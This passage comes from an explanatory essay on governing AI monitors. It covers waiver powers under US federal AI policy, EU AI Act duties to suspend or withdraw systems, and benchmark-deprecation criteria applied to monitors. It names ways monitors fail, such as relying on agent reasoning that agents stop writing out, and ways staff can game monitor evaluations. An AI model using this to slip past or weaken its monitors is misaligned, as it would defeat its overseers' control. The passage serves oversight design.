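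Under M-25-21, an agency's chief AI officer can also waive the practices for a particular system, but must justify each waiver in writing, renew it every year, report it to OMB and publish a summary. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that the Department of Homeland Security has since given its chief AI officer a much broader power to waive any requirement in its own AI directive, including the prohibitions. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule" and pointed out that the waivers need no independent review and have no expiry date. The department says that waivers must be consistent with the law and government-wide policy, which limits them somewhat. The sample stop rule also allows an exception, but only once, for four weeks and with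 published reasons.

Under *Article 20* of the EU's AI Act, the developer of a "high-risk" system must immediately bring it into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, "as appropriate", if it has reason to think the system breaches the Act. Under *Article 26*, an organisation using a high-risk system must suspend its use and inform the developer and the authorities if it has reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must also keep the system's logs for at least six months.

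Neither duty applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies them from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then come under the Act only if someone significantly changes their design, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company could therefore avoid new duties by leaving a poor overseer as it is instead of redesigning it.

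### Retiring part of an instrument

Researchers have worked out a fuller procedure for benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to compare AI models. Like an overseer, a benchmark can stop working while people still rely on it. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) proposes seven criteria for withdrawing a benchmark fully or in part. The middle column below adds a counterpart for overseers.

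| Problem with a benchmark | Counterpart in an overseer | Suggested response for the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation: models score near the maximum | It finds only what other controls already catch | Not specified |
| Contamination: models have memorised the answers | Its prompt contains the test cases | Often partial withdrawal |
| Statistical bias: one answer is far too common | It looks accurate because nearly every session is innocent | Often partial withdrawal |
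| Many wrong labels | Staff recorded its false alarms as violations | Depends on how many |
| Obsolete task | Software now makes the violation impossible | Usually full withdrawal |
| Invalid assumptions | It relies on agents writing out their reasoning, and they no longer do | Usually full withdrawal |
| Changed meanings | The company has redefined "sensitive data" | Not specified |

The choice between partial and full withdrawal depends on whether anything sound would remain. San Joaquin and colleagues cite an analysis of MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, that found errors in 57% of the virology questions it examined but in about 6.5% of questions overall. Someone could withdraw or correct the virology questions and keep the rest. But correcting a task's answers achieves nothing if the task no longer matters.

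Whoever withdraws a benchmark should publish a report that gives the reasons, a timetable, any alternatives, and advice on how to interpret past results. A partly withdrawn benchmark also gets a new version number, so nobody compares scores from different versions by mistake. An operator who removes one kind of finding from a monitor should give the monitor a new version number for the same reason.

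Benchmark developers may resist withdrawal to protect their earlier work and reputations, so San Joaquin and colleagues would let outside bodies such as government agencies start the process. Developers could then appeal through a named contact, on a set timeline, or propose partial withdrawal instead. Staff who rely on an overseer could have a similar right to appeal, particularly if they know of useful findings that the measurements missed. But the proposal comes with no evidence that it works, and its two worked examples are partly fictional.

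### Are fixed limits arbitrary?

San Joaquin and colleagues set no thresholds. They describe their criteria as "soft" guidance that should develop through precedent, as case law does. This approach has an advantage because nobody can foresee every way an instrument will fail. It also avoids the complaint that a limit is arbitrary, since there is no principled reason to accept 10 hours per violation but reject 11.

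But a wrong decision does little harm when the case is close to a sensible limit. In the example where the company retired its monitor, each additional violation took about 11.4 hours and the limit was 10, so keeping the monitor would have wasted only about 4 hours a week. Google's limit of 10% effective false positives is a round number too, and a check's author can still use it to decide when to fix the check.

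The estimated chance of disaster deserves more suspicion, because a tenfold change in it moved the company's limit from 10 hours to 100. The company should write down how it reached that estimate and let people challenge it before the results come in. Someone who proposes a much higher chance of disaster only after the monitor has failed may be right, but should have to produce new evidence.

The more serious objection is that a team can game the results by planting easy cases, defining "violation" narrowly, or moving awkward findings into a category that doesn't count. The sample rule makes this harder. It has the audit team choose the cases, and it requires recall as well as a limit on cost, so the monitor can't pass by reporting almost nothing. The rule should also treat any change to the definition of a violation as a repair that requires new measurements.

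These precautions won't stop a determined manager, but people can also manipulate a decision that has no fixed limit, and that is harder for others to notice. FedScoop could spot the reclassified systems because federal agencies have to publish inventories of their AI, which let it compare the old and new entries. A company can get some of the same protection by keeping every version of its stop rule and recording when each change was made and who approved it.
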